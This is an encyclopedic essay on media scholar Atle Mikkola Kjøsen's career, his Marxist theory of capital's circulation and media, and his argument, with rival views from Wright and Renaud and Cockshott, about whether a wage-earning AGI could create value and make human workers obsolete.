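# Atle Mikkola Kjøsen: his career, his media theory and his Marxist analysis of AI

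## Career, and the Marxist terms his work uses

Atle Mikkola Kjøsen is a media scholar at Western University (formally the University of Western Ontario) in London, Ontario, who works on Karl Marx's economic theory. He is known mainly for arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, could create value in Marx's sense, so capitalism might continue without people. He also co-wrote *Inhuman Power* (2019), a book on AI and capitalism, with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff.

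### Education and posts

Kjøsen took a BA at the University of East Anglia (2000–2003) and an MA at Utrecht University (2004–2005), according to the curriculum vitae in his dissertation, *Capital's Media* (2016). He then took a second MA (2008–2010) and a PhD (2010–2016) at Western's Faculty of Information and Media Studies, where he worked as a teaching assistant until 2014 and then as a lecturer until 2016. The dissertation is about how goods and money circulate, and what counts as a medium in a capitalist economy.

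Kjøsen chose Western to work with Dyer-Witheford after reading his *Cyber-Marx* (1999), a Marxist study of high-technology capitalism. Dyer-Witheford became his doctoral supervisor, and in his acknowledgements Kjøsen credits him with encouraging lines of thought that more orthodox Marxists would probably have shut down. Kjøsen wrote "Do Androids Dream of Surplus-Value?", the paper he considers the highlight of his graduate career, for one of Dyer-Witheford's courses.

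Kjøsen's media theory began in Media Philosophies, a seminar run by Bernd Frohmann, who supervised his MA thesis at Western and was second reader of his dissertation. There he had his first academic contact with Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian who counted wheels, clocks and clothing as media; Paul Virilio, the French theorist of speed; and Friedrich Kittler, the German theorist who studied media through their engineering. He also began connecting them with Marx. Kjøsen says he failed many times to get through *Capital* before a student reading group helped him finish it. He and Steinhoff also belonged to a short-lived reading group on accelerationism, the view that capitalism's technological development should be sped up.

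The dissertation lists two undergraduate courses he taught, Alternative Media and The Commodity at the Speed of Light. Kjøsen's outline for *MIT 3902G* (2023) shows that he was still teaching Alternative Media, a course on outlets outside the corporate and state-supported media, in early 2023. That term he also taught the course described in his outline *MIT 3100G Information and the Public Sphere* (2023).

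He was an assistant professor at Western when *Inhuman Power* came out in June 2019. King's College London still listed him as an assistant professor in a 2025 notice for an online seminar on the book, and described his current research as the circulation of capital, with a focus on metrology (the science of measurement) and the economic agency of smart consumer appliances.

### Value, labour-power and surplus-value

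Kjøsen uses terms from *Capital*, Marx's three-volume study of the capitalist economy, in their technical senses. Some are misleading if read in their everyday senses, especially "value", which means neither price nor worth.

Marx begins with the commodity, a useful thing that somebody produces for sale. A quarter of wheat exchanges for a certain number of coats. These goods have no useful property in common that could fix the proportion, so Marx looks for something else they share and finds that both are products of human labour. Value is what makes commodities exchangeable in definite proportions, and its measure is the labour time "socially necessary" to make them under normal conditions, with average skill and intensity. A coat therefore doesn't gain value because its tailor worked slowly.

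Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject this step and explain prices without such a common element. Kjøsen's arguments assume Marx's theory. A reader who rejects that step can still follow them as claims about what the theory implies, but will not learn from them where profits come from.

Labour-power is the capacity to work, as distinct from the work itself, and workers sell it for a wage. Marx calls these workers free in a double sense. They are legally free to sell their labour-power to whomever they like, and they are also "free" of tools, land and workshops, so they have nothing else to sell. The value of labour-power, like that of any other commodity, depends on labour time, in this case the time society needs to produce the food, housing and other goods that keep the worker able to return to work.

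Suppose that a tailor works eight hours a day and that the goods her daily wage buys take four hours to produce. In the first four hours she adds as much value as her employer pays her. In the other four she adds value that he does not pay for, which Marx calls surplus-value and considers the source of profit. The employer has not cheated her, because he paid the full value of what he bought, a day's labour-power. He gains because she works for longer than the four hours it takes to replace that value.

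The surplus can grow in two ways. The employer can lengthen the day, so that nine hours at the same wage give five hours of surplus. Marx calls this absolute surplus-value. The goods that workers live on can also become cheaper to produce. If three hours now cover the wage, an eight-hour day also gives five hours of surplus. Marx calls this relative surplus-value, and machinery is one of the main ways to increase it.

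### Why a machine adds no value of its own

Marx denies that machines are a source of profit. He classes machines, buildings and other lasting equipment as fixed capital, which passes its own value on to the product bit by bit as it wears out but creates no new value.

If the tailor's sewing machine took 1,000 hours of labour to make and lasts 500 working days, it adds two hours of value to each day's coats. If the cloth and thread she uses in a day took six hours to produce, and she works for eight, the day's coats have a value of sixteen hours. The employer's costs come to twelve hours: two for the machine, six for the materials and four for her wage. The machine and materials add only as much value as they cost, so the four-hour difference comes entirely from the tailor's labour. Marx therefore calls spending on equipment and materials constant capital, and spending on labour-power variable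 capital.

In Marx's account, a machine that lets a worker make ten coats a day instead of five produces more coats but not more value. Her eight hours of labour are spread over twice as many coats, so each contains 0.8 hours instead of 1.6. The first employer to install the machine makes an extra profit, because coats still sell at a value that reflects the older, higher average labour time per coat. Once his competitors have the machine too, that average falls and the extra profit disappears. An individual firm can therefore have strong reasons to automate even if machines in general add no value.

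Labour-power is special, according to Marx, because what it costs and what it yields are separate quantities, four hours and eight in the tailor's case. But a machine can also do far more work than went into building it, so the amount of work done cannot explain why the tailor produces a surplus and the machine does not. Marx has to answer that value is a relation between people, who work for one another through the market, and that only their labour time counts towards it. This is a weaker part of the argument because it comes close to settling the matter by definition, and Kjøsen's argument about AGI depends on it.

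### The circuit of capital

Marx writes the movement of capital as the formula M–C...P...C′–M′. M is money, and C is the commodities the capitalist buys with it, here labour-power and means of production. P is production, and the dots show that buying and selling stop while it takes place. C′ is the new product, marked with a prime because its value includes a surplus, and M′ is the larger sum of money from its sale.

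If an hour of labour corresponds to $10, the tailor's employer spends $120 for the day: $40 on labour-power and $80 on cloth, thread and one day's wear on the machine. The tailor makes coats worth $160. If the employer sells them, he gets his $120 back and $40 more. He can spend the $40 on himself and start the next round with $120 again, but if he puts $20 of it back into the business, he starts with $140, and Marx would say that he has accumulated capital.

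By contrast, someone who sells a coat to buy bread follows a sequence that Marx writes C–M–C, which has a natural end because the person eats the bread. A sequence that begins and ends with money is worthwhile only if the second sum is larger than the first, and then there is no particular reason to stop.

In Marx's view, the increase has to come from production, because buying and selling alone create no new value. If the employer overcharges a customer by $10, he is $10 richer and the customer is $10 poorer, so the total has not changed. But he still has to go to market, first to hire the tailor and later to sell the coats she made. If the coats stay in the warehouse, he makes no money from her four hours of surplus labour. As Kjøsen summarises Marx's position, exploitation amounts to nothing without circulation, the buying, selling and moving of commodities and money. The first and last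 of the formula's three stages, purchase and sale, belong to circulation and are the subject of Kjøsen's dissertation.

### The value-form reading

Kjøsen takes a side in a dispute among Marxists over what it means for labour to be "in" a product. On the older view, which he calls substantialist, a worker who uses muscle and brain power to make a coat puts a quantity of value into it, which stays there until somebody buys the coat. Some of Marx's language supports this view, since he calls labour a "value-forming" substance and commodities "crystals" of it.

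The rival interpretation, called the *Neue Marx-Lektüre* (new reading of Marx), began in West Germany in the late 1960s among students of the philosopher Theodor Adorno, such as Hans-Georg Backhaus and Helmut Reichelt. They looked back to early heterodox Marxists such as Isaak Rubin. Followers of this school stress that Marx called the substance of value a *social* one. Weaving and tailoring are different activities, and nothing in the work itself makes an hour of one equal to an hour of the other. People make them equal when they exchange cloth and coats for money. Only then does each kind of work count simply as human labour, which Marx called "abstract labour". On this reading, value is a social relation that appears only through exchange, so a coat by itself has no value.

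Kjøsen illustrates the point with a banana and the cartoon character Pikachu. Both are yellow, and each would still be yellow if the other did not exist. If yellow behaved like value, they would be yellow only when next to each other.

Critics call this reading "circulationist", meaning that it treats exchange as the source of value and leaves out labour. Kjøsen adopts the label for his own purposes but rejects the charge. He relies on Anders Ramsay's argument that exchange needs a labour process to give it something to equate, and that different kinds of labour become abstract labour only through exchange. In the example, the tailor's eight hours are at first only the time one person spent in one workshop. Whether they count socially as eight hours depends on how fast other tailors work and whether anybody wants the coats.

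A defender of the older view could accept much of this, since Marx's "socially necessary" time already takes the other tailors into account. The circuit of capital is harder for the new reading to explain. C′ has its prime before the sale, as if the coats already contained the surplus when they leave the workshop, and Kjøsen himself writes of commodities "impregnated with surplus-value". Elsewhere in the dissertation, he holds that, strictly speaking, a commodity has no value before exchange. The two statements are consistent only if the surplus in C′ is provisional until the coats are sold. His own solution is similar. He argues that value arises neither in production nor in exchange, because each presupposes the other.

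Followers of this reading also put great weight on what Marx called form-determination, the idea that in a capitalist economy a thing's social form, more than its physical make-up, decides what people do with it. Anyone can sit on a chair, but the owner of a chair shop treats his chairs as commodities rather than seats because he needs to sell them. Marx likewise says that he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". The same man can be a seller in the morning and a buyer in the afternoon, and someone counts as a capitalist or a worker because of what he owns and what he has to sell.

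If value comes from the physical expenditure of human muscle and brain, a machine cannot create any, because it has neither. A value-form reader of Marx has to find the reason in the machine's social position instead, since somebody else owns it and it has no labour-power of its own to sell.

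## 2010–2016: How goods and money move, and what counts as a medium

Kjøsen wrote his master's thesis at Western, *An Accident of Value: A Marxist-Virilian Analysis of Digital Piracy* (2010), on illegal file-sharing. He argued that a commodity can move too fast for anybody to make money from it. A record company presses a CD, ships it and sells it, and each step takes time. Online, a new copy of a song is created only when it arrives on somebody's computer, so production, delivery and acquisition happen together. With no time between them, the song may never become something that a buyer has to pay for. Manzerolle and Kjøsen returned to the argument in *The Communication of Capital* (2012), where they wrote that the circuit then "leaks value".

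Speed can't be the whole explanation, because a paid download travels as fast as a pirated one. The difference is whether the seller can stop people from copying the file without paying. Kjøsen later allowed for this in his dissertation, where he counts digital locks on files as a way of storing a commodity and protecting its value from theft.

### Why capital has to circulate quickly

Kjøsen wrote the 2012 article with Vincent Manzerolle, a fellow doctoral student at Western. They treat every day of circulation as a day lost because, in Marx's account, only production creates surplus-value. Money tied up in unsold goods, on a ship or in a shop, pays for no production.

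As a hypothetical example, suppose that $100 of capital yields $10 of surplus each time it completes the circuit, which takes 30 days of production and 60 of circulation. The capital turns over 4 times in a 360-day year and yields $40. If the owner cuts circulation to 30 days, it turns over 6 times and yields $60. With no circulation time, it would turn over 12 times and yield $120, the most possible with a 30-day production process.

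The extra money comes from additional days of work, not from faster ships as such. People work 120 days of the year in the first case and 180 in the second, and in both they produce $10 of surplus every 30 days. An owner could also keep production going all year by staggering three capitals of $100, with one in production while the other two are in circulation. If circulation takes only 30 days, two capitals are enough. This is what Manzerolle and Kjøsen mean when they write, following Marx, that the speed of turnover can substitute for the volume of capital.

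In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx describes several barriers that slow circulation. Goods take time to cross space, and they must find a buyer who needs them and has the money to pay. Faster ships and better roads shorten the journey, which Marx called the annihilation of space by time. Advertising stimulates need, and credit helps people who are short of money.

Manzerolle and Kjøsen were interested in mobile phones because a phone can deal with several of these barriers at once. It can show its owner an advertisement, take the payment and record the purchase for use in the next advertisement. Their main example is near field communication, the radio standard behind tap-to-pay, which works at distances under four centimetres. In the United States, the phone companies Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile had joined Visa, Mastercard and American Express in a payment network that used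 it. Manzerolle and Kjøsen expected such systems to make many service jobs obsolete, partly through automation and partly because customers would do the work themselves, unpaid. They returned to the subject in a 2014 piece on apps. Kjøsen later summarised it as arguing that companies extract information from people's use of phones and tablets and speed up sales by matching particular goods with particular buyers.

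Another example, the transatlantic cable that Hibernia Atlantic was then building, fits the theory less well. It was the first new one in a decade, and its route, about 310 miles shorter, would cut transmission between London and New York from 65 milliseconds to 59. One millisecond could be worth as much as $100 million a year to a high-frequency trading firm. But saving six milliseconds does not give a factory time for another round of production. Traders pay for the faster cable to get their orders in before their rivals, and the advantage lasts only until the rivals use it too.

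Manzerolle and Kjøsen also follow Marx in claiming that the drive for speed has a limit. If circulation time fell to zero, they argue, exchange would disappear and capital with it, since nobody could turn surplus-value into money. But a sale that takes no time is still a sale, and in the illustration above the owner with no circulation time earns the most. The claim holds only if zero circulation time means that people no longer have to exchange anything, which fits piracy better than very fast sales.

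### People as programmable parts

The 2012 article already treats capital as the "subject" of communication, meaning that the process serves the growth of capital, with workers and capitalists as relays. In *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, Kjøsen (2013) worked out what this implies for the people involved. He took his main tools from Friedrich Kittler, who had adapted a model by the American engineer Claude Shannon. In Shannon's model, a source selects a message, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, the signal passes through a channel, and a receiver decodes it for its destination. Kittler stressed that the model applies regardless of whether "humans or gods or technical devices" occupy these positions.

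Kjøsen applies this to the circuit of capital. Value is the signal, commodities and money are the forms that carry it, and buying and selling transmit it by encoding and decoding it. People matter only through the positions they occupy, such as buyer, seller, worker or capitalist. He calls them "programmable human matter" and, in one heading, writes their program as a computer instruction: "IF you inhabit an economic category, THEN execute its logic".

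A capitalist may be kind, as a worker in *Capital* concedes to his employer, but if his competitors adopt a cheaper method of production, he has to adopt it too or go out of business. A convinced anarchist still has to buy groceries. Kjøsen compares such people to a "jammed machine", the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's term for an animal whose surroundings leave it no alternatives. A worker with nothing to sell but her labour-power is in the same position.

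These examples show that people act under constraint, but not that they are "programmed". The anarchist can choose her shop, put off the purchase, steal the groceries or join a rent strike. Kjøsen calls exchange "completely predictable" from the standpoint of capital as a whole, but adds in a footnote that an individual firm has no guarantee of finding buyers. He also admits that his model has no place for noise, the interference that is central to Shannon's theory. He asks whether class struggle or piracy might be the noise, or whether noise might be what allows capital to expand, and leaves both questions open.

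Kjøsen knew that Kittler and Marx were an odd pairing, since Kittler wrote dismissively of "so-called Man", while Marx considered labour and imagination distinctively human. In the article, Kjøsen tests how much of Marx's theory still holds if people lose their privileged place in it. To do this, he assumes that production, exploitation and class struggle carry on "as if on autopilot".

### A medium is whatever does the work of one

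Kjøsen begins his 2016 dissertation by complaining that Marxists have written at length about who owns newspapers and television stations and about the propaganda these outlets carry, but have hardly asked what a medium is. The media scholar Christian Fuchs had come closest, by sorting media according to their roles in the circuit of capital. But in Fuchs's scheme, media can be machinery, commodities, infrastructure and much else, and Kjøsen objects that such a broad category explains almost nothing.

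Kjøsen's own answer extends Marx's idea of form-determination from commodities to media. He argues that nothing is a medium by nature, and that a thing becomes one of capital's media when it functions within circulation and for the sake of circulation. A container ship is a machine for the shipping company, which uses it to produce transport as a service, but a medium for the manufacturer whose goods are on board.

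People can be media too. Marx remarks in *Capital* that commodities cannot take themselves to market, so their owners must take them. Kjøsen reads the owner as the first of capital's media to appear in the book. A woman who carries goods on her back does the same work as a truck, but more slowly and with a smaller load. Some commodities, such as houses, stay where they are when they are sold, and only the documents change hands.

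This definition is narrower than Fuchs's because it excludes looms, as well as newspapers that don't help sell anything. It is still very wide, since almost anything can help a sale, so it needs an account of what media do. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis had distinguished media that carry things across space from media that preserve them through time. Kittler, with the computer in mind, added processing. Kjøsen uses these functions of transfer, storage and processing to explain how capital gets past five barriers: space, time, lack of need, perishability and lack of money. A refrigerated container, for example, carries fish across an ocean and keeps it saleable. Processing can help overcome lack of need, as in a method Amazon patented in 2013 for sending packages towards an area before anybody there had ordered them, using software to predict where buyers would turn up. If none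 did, Amazon could reroute the package, discount it or give it away.

Many of capital's media also belong to what Marx called the general conditions of production, the infrastructure that serves all firms in an area. This infrastructure is often too expensive or too slow to pay off for a single investor, so the state builds it. Kjøsen notes that the public paid for almost every container port built in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, though private companies run them for profit.

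He also argues that goods move towards money. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, food left places where people were starving, because the hungry could not pay for it. This example is strong, since need alone would have sent the food the other way. His example from the 2014 Ebola outbreak is weaker. The World Food Programme increased food deliveries in northern Liberia so that people would stay in their villages and not spread the disease. Kjøsen concludes that commodities normally make people travel to market. But the programme's regional director said the deliveries also spared people the trip to their fields, so hunger explains these journeys at least as well as the commodity does.

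### Containers, distribution centres and tills

Part two of the dissertation follows goods from the port to the shop and the customer's money back to the seller. Before containers, dockers loaded sacks, barrels and crates piece by piece, a method called breakbulk shipping. The standard container, typically twenty feet long in Kjøsen's account, has identical fittings at its corners, so cranes can lift any box and twist locks can hold one on top of another. In intermodal transport, the same box goes from a ship to a railway wagon, where it may travel stacked two high, and then to a truck, without anybody unpacking it. If this cut the 60 days of circulation in the earlier illustration to 50, the annual surplus would rise from $40 to $45.

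Traditional warehouses stored goods that manufacturers had shipped in the hope that someone would buy them. Distribution centres instead respond to demand further down the supply chain and try to keep goods moving. Kjøsen's chief example is Walmart, where conveyors and sensors use barcoded labels to route each carton to its next destination or to storage on site.

At the till, a scanner reads the barcode and the shop records what it sold, when and at what price. The retailer uses these records to forecast demand and decide where to place its stock. Kjøsen pairs the scanner with Visa's card system, his only case study of a medium for money. The buyer's bank authorises the payment, the banks exchange the transaction details (clearing), and then they move the money (settlement). A customer can leave with a coat well before the seller has money to reinvest, so in Kjøsen's terms the goods have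 finished circulating while part of the seller's capital is still on its way back.

### Where the workers went

Kjøsen expected other Marxists to object. In the early 1980s David McNally had accused Innis of fetishism, Marx's word for mistaking a relation between people for a property of things, because Innis paid so much attention to trade and the physical qualities of goods. McNally called combining Marx and Innis at the level of circulation "fundamentally misguided". Kjøsen was attempting much the same combination, and his account of supply chains treats most people only as parts of the equipment.

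He replies in a passage headed "A note on labour and human beings". He writes that labour, exploitation and class struggle recede because he has chosen to look at capital from the side of circulation, and he presents the result as a partial reading of Marx. He accepts that workers resist, and calls class struggle the "engine" of capitalism, without which there would be no surplus-value to circulate. He also thinks research on working conditions in a given industry tends to reach predictable conclusions, and other scholars had already done it well for logistics. He concedes that a critic could "correctly" accuse his presentation of veering towards fetishism, but argues that Marx wrote the second volume of *Capital* in a similar way, with little reference to what people do, because in circulation their relations really take the form of relations between things.

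That is a fair defence of the method, but a theory of circulation also needs to account for the value some workers add and the power some have to disrupt circulation. Kjøsen treats all the labour he discusses as if it added no value and only helped to turn goods into money. As he notes in the dissertation, however, Marx counted transport as a branch of production, so on Marx's account a truck driver can produce surplus-value. Manzerolle and Kjøsen had also cited research showing that leaner distribution networks strengthen the bargaining position of workers at strategic points. If speed matters as much as the theory claims, a port strike is one of the main threats to circulation, and a description that assumes normal running cannot show it.

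### Roles that something else could fill

In the same note, Kjøsen calls truck drivers, crane operators and warehouse pickers the "thinking organs" of capital's media. They supply the equipment with a consciousness and a will, since a truck "does not usually drive itself". One can read this as preparation for his work on AI, although the dissertation is about logistics. He defines the workers' role by its function, so it need not be filled by a human being. If software can steer the truck, the truck is still a medium and the goods still reach the market.

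Kjøsen had drawn the link for circulation himself three years earlier, arguing in the postscript to the 2013 article that machines, robots, androids and software bots could take over the part people play in moving capital. Trading algorithms were already buying and selling securities, and shoppers were already paying at self-service checkouts without a cashier. This poses little problem for Marx's theory of value, which holds that buying and selling add no value, whoever or whatever does them.

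Production is a harder case because the theory depends on human labour there. In 2013 Kjøsen doubted whether AI would ever match the flexibility and generality of human intelligence, but he thought AI challenged a theory of value built entirely around human beings. He ended the postscript by asking under what conditions, "science fictional or otherwise", a non-human could work and create value.

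## Could a machine create value? His argument about AGI, to 2019

Kjøsen had already taken up that question in "Do Androids Dream of Surplus-Value?", the paper he wrote for Dyer-Witheford's course. In *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021) date it to 2013 and say it subjects Marx's theory of value to the vision of a future with androids. Kjøsen wrote a draft called "Perfect Machines" around 2017, and in 2018 the journal *Maske und Kothurn* published his 38-page article "Träumen Androiden vom Mehrwert?", which is the earlier paper's title in German.

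In April 2017 Dyer-Witheford and colleagues also gave a panel at Hofstra University in New York State, where they first presented some of the ideas in *Inhuman Power*. The book's third chapter, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", is the last version of the argument. It has much in common with Kjøsen's draft, but it is credited to three people, so the wording is not his alone.

### What only people can do, according to Marx

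Marx thought that only human beings labour. He wrote that bees build honeycombs that put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect imagines the building before starting work. People can ask why they are making something and how they might make it differently, and they can do almost any kind of work, while animals keep to the activities of their species. For Marx, a working horse is therefore part of the equipment, like the cart it pulls.

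Dyer-Witheford and colleagues dispute where he drew this line, citing research on animal behaviour. Renaud and Cockshott (2016), in *Humans, Robots and Values*, had made the same point about spiders. When researchers put a spider on top of a pencil in a closed bottle, with prey on top of another pencil, the spider planned a route to it. Machines blur the line too. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, a win that Khreiche (2020), in his *Book Review* of *Inhuman Power*, calls a striking challenge to the idea that only people are creative.

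But AlphaGo only plays Go. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long review on the website Non.copyriot, sets out the chapter's position that a system confined to strictly defined tasks does not labour, however inventive it is. In Marx's comparison of the bee and the architect, AlphaGo is still a bee. An AGI would be different, because it could take on tasks that nobody had programmed it for and apply in one field what it had learned in another. The chapter leaves open whether it would also need to be conscious. This departs from Marx more than it may seem to, since the architect's advantage over the bee was that he had the building in mind before he built it.

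### Why ability is not enough

Kjøsen argues that an AGI's ability to labour does not by itself mean that it creates value. People labour in every kind of society, but their work creates value only where they produce for exchange, and surplus-value only where they sell their labour-power to someone else.

An AGI that a company buys is therefore fixed capital, like the tailor's sewing machine. Even if it runs the whole workshop and designs next year's coats, it only passes on what it cost. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues recount at the start of the book that Geordie Rose, owner of a Vancouver start-up that was trying to build humanoid robots with general intelligence, said such a machine would be "the most valuable thing ever created". On Kjøsen's argument, it could be worth a fortune to its owner without creating any value in Marx's sense.

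The "perfect machine" of the chapter's title comes from the *Grundrisse*, where Marx wrote that a machine that never wore out, like a perpetual motion machine, would correspond most fully to the idea of a machine because it would work for free. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff update this idea with the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, machines that collect raw materials and build copies of themselves. The value of such a machine would fall towards zero.

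*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* then argues that a machine this perfect and this intelligent stops being fixed capital and becomes variable capital, or living labour. Perfection and intelligence alone don't establish this. Wind, for example, passes on no value to the flour that a windmill grinds, yet it is not a worker. The argument also needs a premise about the machine's place in society, which Kjøsen takes from Marx's account of the worker who is free in a double sense.

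### An AGI that works for wages

To be free in the first sense, an AGI would have to own its labour-power and be able to sell it, so the law would have to treat it as a person, as it already treats companies. To be free in the second sense, it would have to lack the means to sustain itself. An AGI needs electricity and computing power. If it has to buy these from other people and has nothing to sell but its labour-power, it has to work for a wage. It would then compete for jobs with people and other AGIs, and would have to keep updating its software, much as workers retrain.

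The following figures are hypothetical and include the tailor from earlier for comparison. They leave out cloth and other materials, which pass on the same value whoever does the work.

| Hours per day | Tailor | Owned AGI | Waged AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time worked | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Cost to the employer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| New value | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Surplus | 4 | 0 | 23 |

The owned AGI passes on one hour of value a day and adds no new value. The waged AGI needs a wage equal to one hour's value to pay for its electricity and computation, but it works 24 hours a day and so yields 23 hours of surplus value. The two machines could be identical except that one sells its labour-power and somebody else owns the other.

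These figures assume that an hour of the AGI's work counts as an hour of average social labour. That is a large assumption, because the value of a coat depends on how much labour time coats normally take. If most coats came from workshops with owned AGIs, where no labour takes place in Marx's sense, the normal labour time for a coat would fall to almost nothing, apart from the labour in the cloth. The waged AGI's 24 hours would then count for almost nothing too. It can yield its 23 hours only in a trade where most producers still hire their workers, human or otherwise.

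### "An obsolete species"

If waged AGIs were available on the terms in the table, employers would prefer them to people, who cost four times as much and can't work around the clock. Marx had argued in *Capital* that the growth of machinery tends to produce a surplus population, people whom employers no longer need. They normally serve as a reserve that firms can hire in good times and that keeps wages down in bad ones. With enough AGIs looking for work, employers would not need people even as a reserve, and human beings would become, in Kjøsen's words, "an obsolete species". Chapter 3 compares humanity to "outdated hardware". The economy would not need people as customers either, since firms could sell to one another and to AGIs, which would spend their wages on power and computation.

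The book's argument is much more conditional than its publicity. According to the description at the bookshop Powell's, AI on its current trajectory "will render humanity obsolete" or turn people into transhumans who work for a wage until the heat death of the universe, unless a communist revolution prevents it. The argument depends on several conditions, including a legal system that recognises machines as persons.

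Kjøsen also draws on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) considers what might follow AGI. In one scenario, a machine that can improve its own design builds better and better versions of itself, an idea that also appears in chapter 3. Bostrom also imagines a market full of digital workers that are cheap to copy. Competition pushes their wages down to the cost of running them, and the economy could grow enormously with nobody left to enjoy it. Kjøsen's waged AGI is in much the same position as these workers, but Bostrom reaches his conclusion without Marx's theory of value.

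The other thinker he uses is Nick Land, the British philosopher behind right accelerationism, who argued in a 2014 essay that capitalism and artificial intelligence are essentially the same process. In *Inhuman Power*'s summary of Land, the union of capital and AI leads to "capital's emancipation from the human" (quoted in Popowich 2021, *Compound Brain or General Intellect?*). Left accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams hope instead that full automation will free people from work and capitalism.

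Kjøsen calls Land's accelerationism the only sensible kind because he agrees with its forecast of where acceleration leads. If AGIs can replace workers as well as tools, the left is wrong to hope that automation will end capitalism, because faster technological development gives capital a way to carry on without people. Land celebrates this outcome, but Kjøsen opposes it and calls it "superintelligent barbarism".

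Steinhoff and Kjøsen were still making a version of this criticism in 2021. They wrote that left accelerationists had dropped the conflict between capital and labour and ignored the question of how capital would end. Acceleration, they argued, might instead lead to the future imagined by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass people in everything but still sees a need for "business models". They allowed that newer strands such as xenofeminism, a feminist form of accelerationism, might change their minds. A left accelerationist could reply that Kjøsen's forecast depends on political defeat, since a movement strong enough to take over automated industry would not have to leave it to capital.

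Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024) has the title of Kjøsen's android paper as its subtitle. It cites the paper with approval for the point that even sophisticated robots are "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored in machines. It concludes that a world where self-replicating robots did everything would have no surplus-value and therefore no capitalism. Kjøsen could agree, as long as somebody owns the robots. The article does not answer his argument about waged AGI, because it does not consider robots that sell their labour-power.

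It is more useful on human obsolescence, because it describes earlier predictions that failed. In 1973 Jack Peel, an official of the European Common Market, predicted that fewer than half of working-age people would have jobs well before the end of the century. In the 1990s about 27.8 million people in Britain had jobs, out of a working population of some 35 million. But the machines of that period replaced people in particular jobs, and the people they replaced could move to other jobs. An AGI could do those other jobs too, so this record is weak evidence against Kjøsen.

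### Does the machine have to sell its labour?

Other Marxists have asked whether machines can create value, but without using wages as the test. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, begins by imagining a taxi driver hidden in a box. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives in exactly the same way and costs as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. Passengers notice nothing and the company's profit stays the same, so the robot seems to produce whatever surplus the driver did.

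Wright considers the usual Marxist replies and rejects them. One is that value is a social relation between people, so a robot cannot create it. He calls this dogmatic because it restates the theory that the robot example puts in doubt. His objection is also a problem for Kjøsen, whose distinction between the owned and the waged AGI depends on treating value as a social relation.

Wright's own solution is to compare workers and machines over time. Suppose that Uber has switched to robots while Lyft has kept its human drivers, and people start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Uber's robots carry on as before, but Lyft's drivers notice the demand and start carrying food between passengers, so Lyft's profits rise. Wright concludes that people have "universal causal powers", meaning that they can find ways to work harder or smarter in any kind of production, while machines have only particular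 causal powers. He makes this claim about existing machines. A future robot taxi might notice the new market too, and he would call it "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus-value until it became obsolete.

Wright and Kjøsen both think that a machine could create value in principle, but they would disagree about a robot taxi that belongs to Uber and notices a market for food deliveries. Wright would say that the taxi produces surplus-value because of what it can do, while Kjøsen would say that it produces none because Uber owns it.

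Wright's test doesn't account well for ordinary workers. On Marx's account, a tailor who sews the same way for twenty years produces four hours of surplus every day without having a new idea. Wright says that such workers reproduce the existing level of surplus-value, but so does the robot in the box. He explains why profits change but not why they exist, which Marx also wanted to explain. Kjøsen's account explains the tailor's case better.

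The taxi company's profit still needs an explanation. A Marxist can say that the company receives surplus-value produced by workers at other firms, because competition redistributes surplus-value between firms and a highly automated firm can receive more than its own workers produce. That can explain one company's profit, but it could not explain profits if every company replaced its workers with robots.

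### Profits without workers

Renaud and Cockshott take up this case. They begin with a problem for anyone who thinks labour is special because it yields more than it costs. If economists measured the value of everything in barrels of oil, they would find that producing a barrel takes less than a barrel. Oil would then seem to create a surplus, as would steel or electricity if either were the measure.

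Renaud and Cockshott prefer labour as the measure because it predicts prices better. They report a correlation of more than 95 per cent, in almost any country, between the labour an industry's output requires and the price it sells for. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because large industries employ more people and sell more than small ones, which alone can produce a high correlation. They also think the relationship holds only while people are indispensable to production. Kjøsen's theory has no such limit, because it depends on whether workers, human or machine, sell their labour-power.

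Renaud and Cockshott use von Neumann's model of a growing economy to see what would happen without people. The model treats labour as a product made from food, clothes and whatever else workers need to live. They replace the workers with robots. Suppose, for example, that firms begin the year with 100 robots and the materials and power they require, and end it with 110 robots and 10 per cent more of everything else. The economy has grown by 10 per cent. At the model's prices, each firm has also made a 10 per cent profit, even though nobody has earned a wage and there are no human customers.

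In another version, the economy does not grow and the whole surplus goes on luxuries for the robots' owners. Workers would then be redundant, but not the whole human species, since a few people would live very well. Renaud and Cockshott think a computer could also take over the capitalist's role, so even the owners might eventually be dispensable.

A defender of Kjøsen could answer that these robot firms make profits but create no value, so their economy is no longer capitalism in Marx's sense. That would save the theory, but people would still be out of work, and the firms would still buy, sell, compete and reinvest. The model leads to roughly the future that Kjøsen fears without his hardest step, turning the machine into a wage worker, so his conclusion is more plausible than his argument for it. Neither Wright nor Renaud and Cockshott mention him, and he does not appear to have replied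 to them or to Socialist Studies.

### Why pay a machine?

The hardest step is hiring the AGI instead of owning it, because a firm has no obvious reason to do so. In the table, both AGIs cost one hour a day, do the same work and make the same coats, which sell for the same price. A capitalist's accounts show costs and sales, but not the 23 hours of surplus-value. She would gain nothing by hiring the AGI and would take on new risks, since a hired machine could ask for more money, go on strike or leave for a competitor. Renting an AGI from another company would not make it a wage worker, because the fee would go to its owner.

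Capitalists as a class might have a reason to pay machines wages. If Marx is right that profit comes from surplus-value, an economy of owned machines eventually has no profit, so somebody has to work for wages. But no single firm can solve that problem by paying its own machines. Each does better by owning its AGIs and hoping that others will hire theirs.

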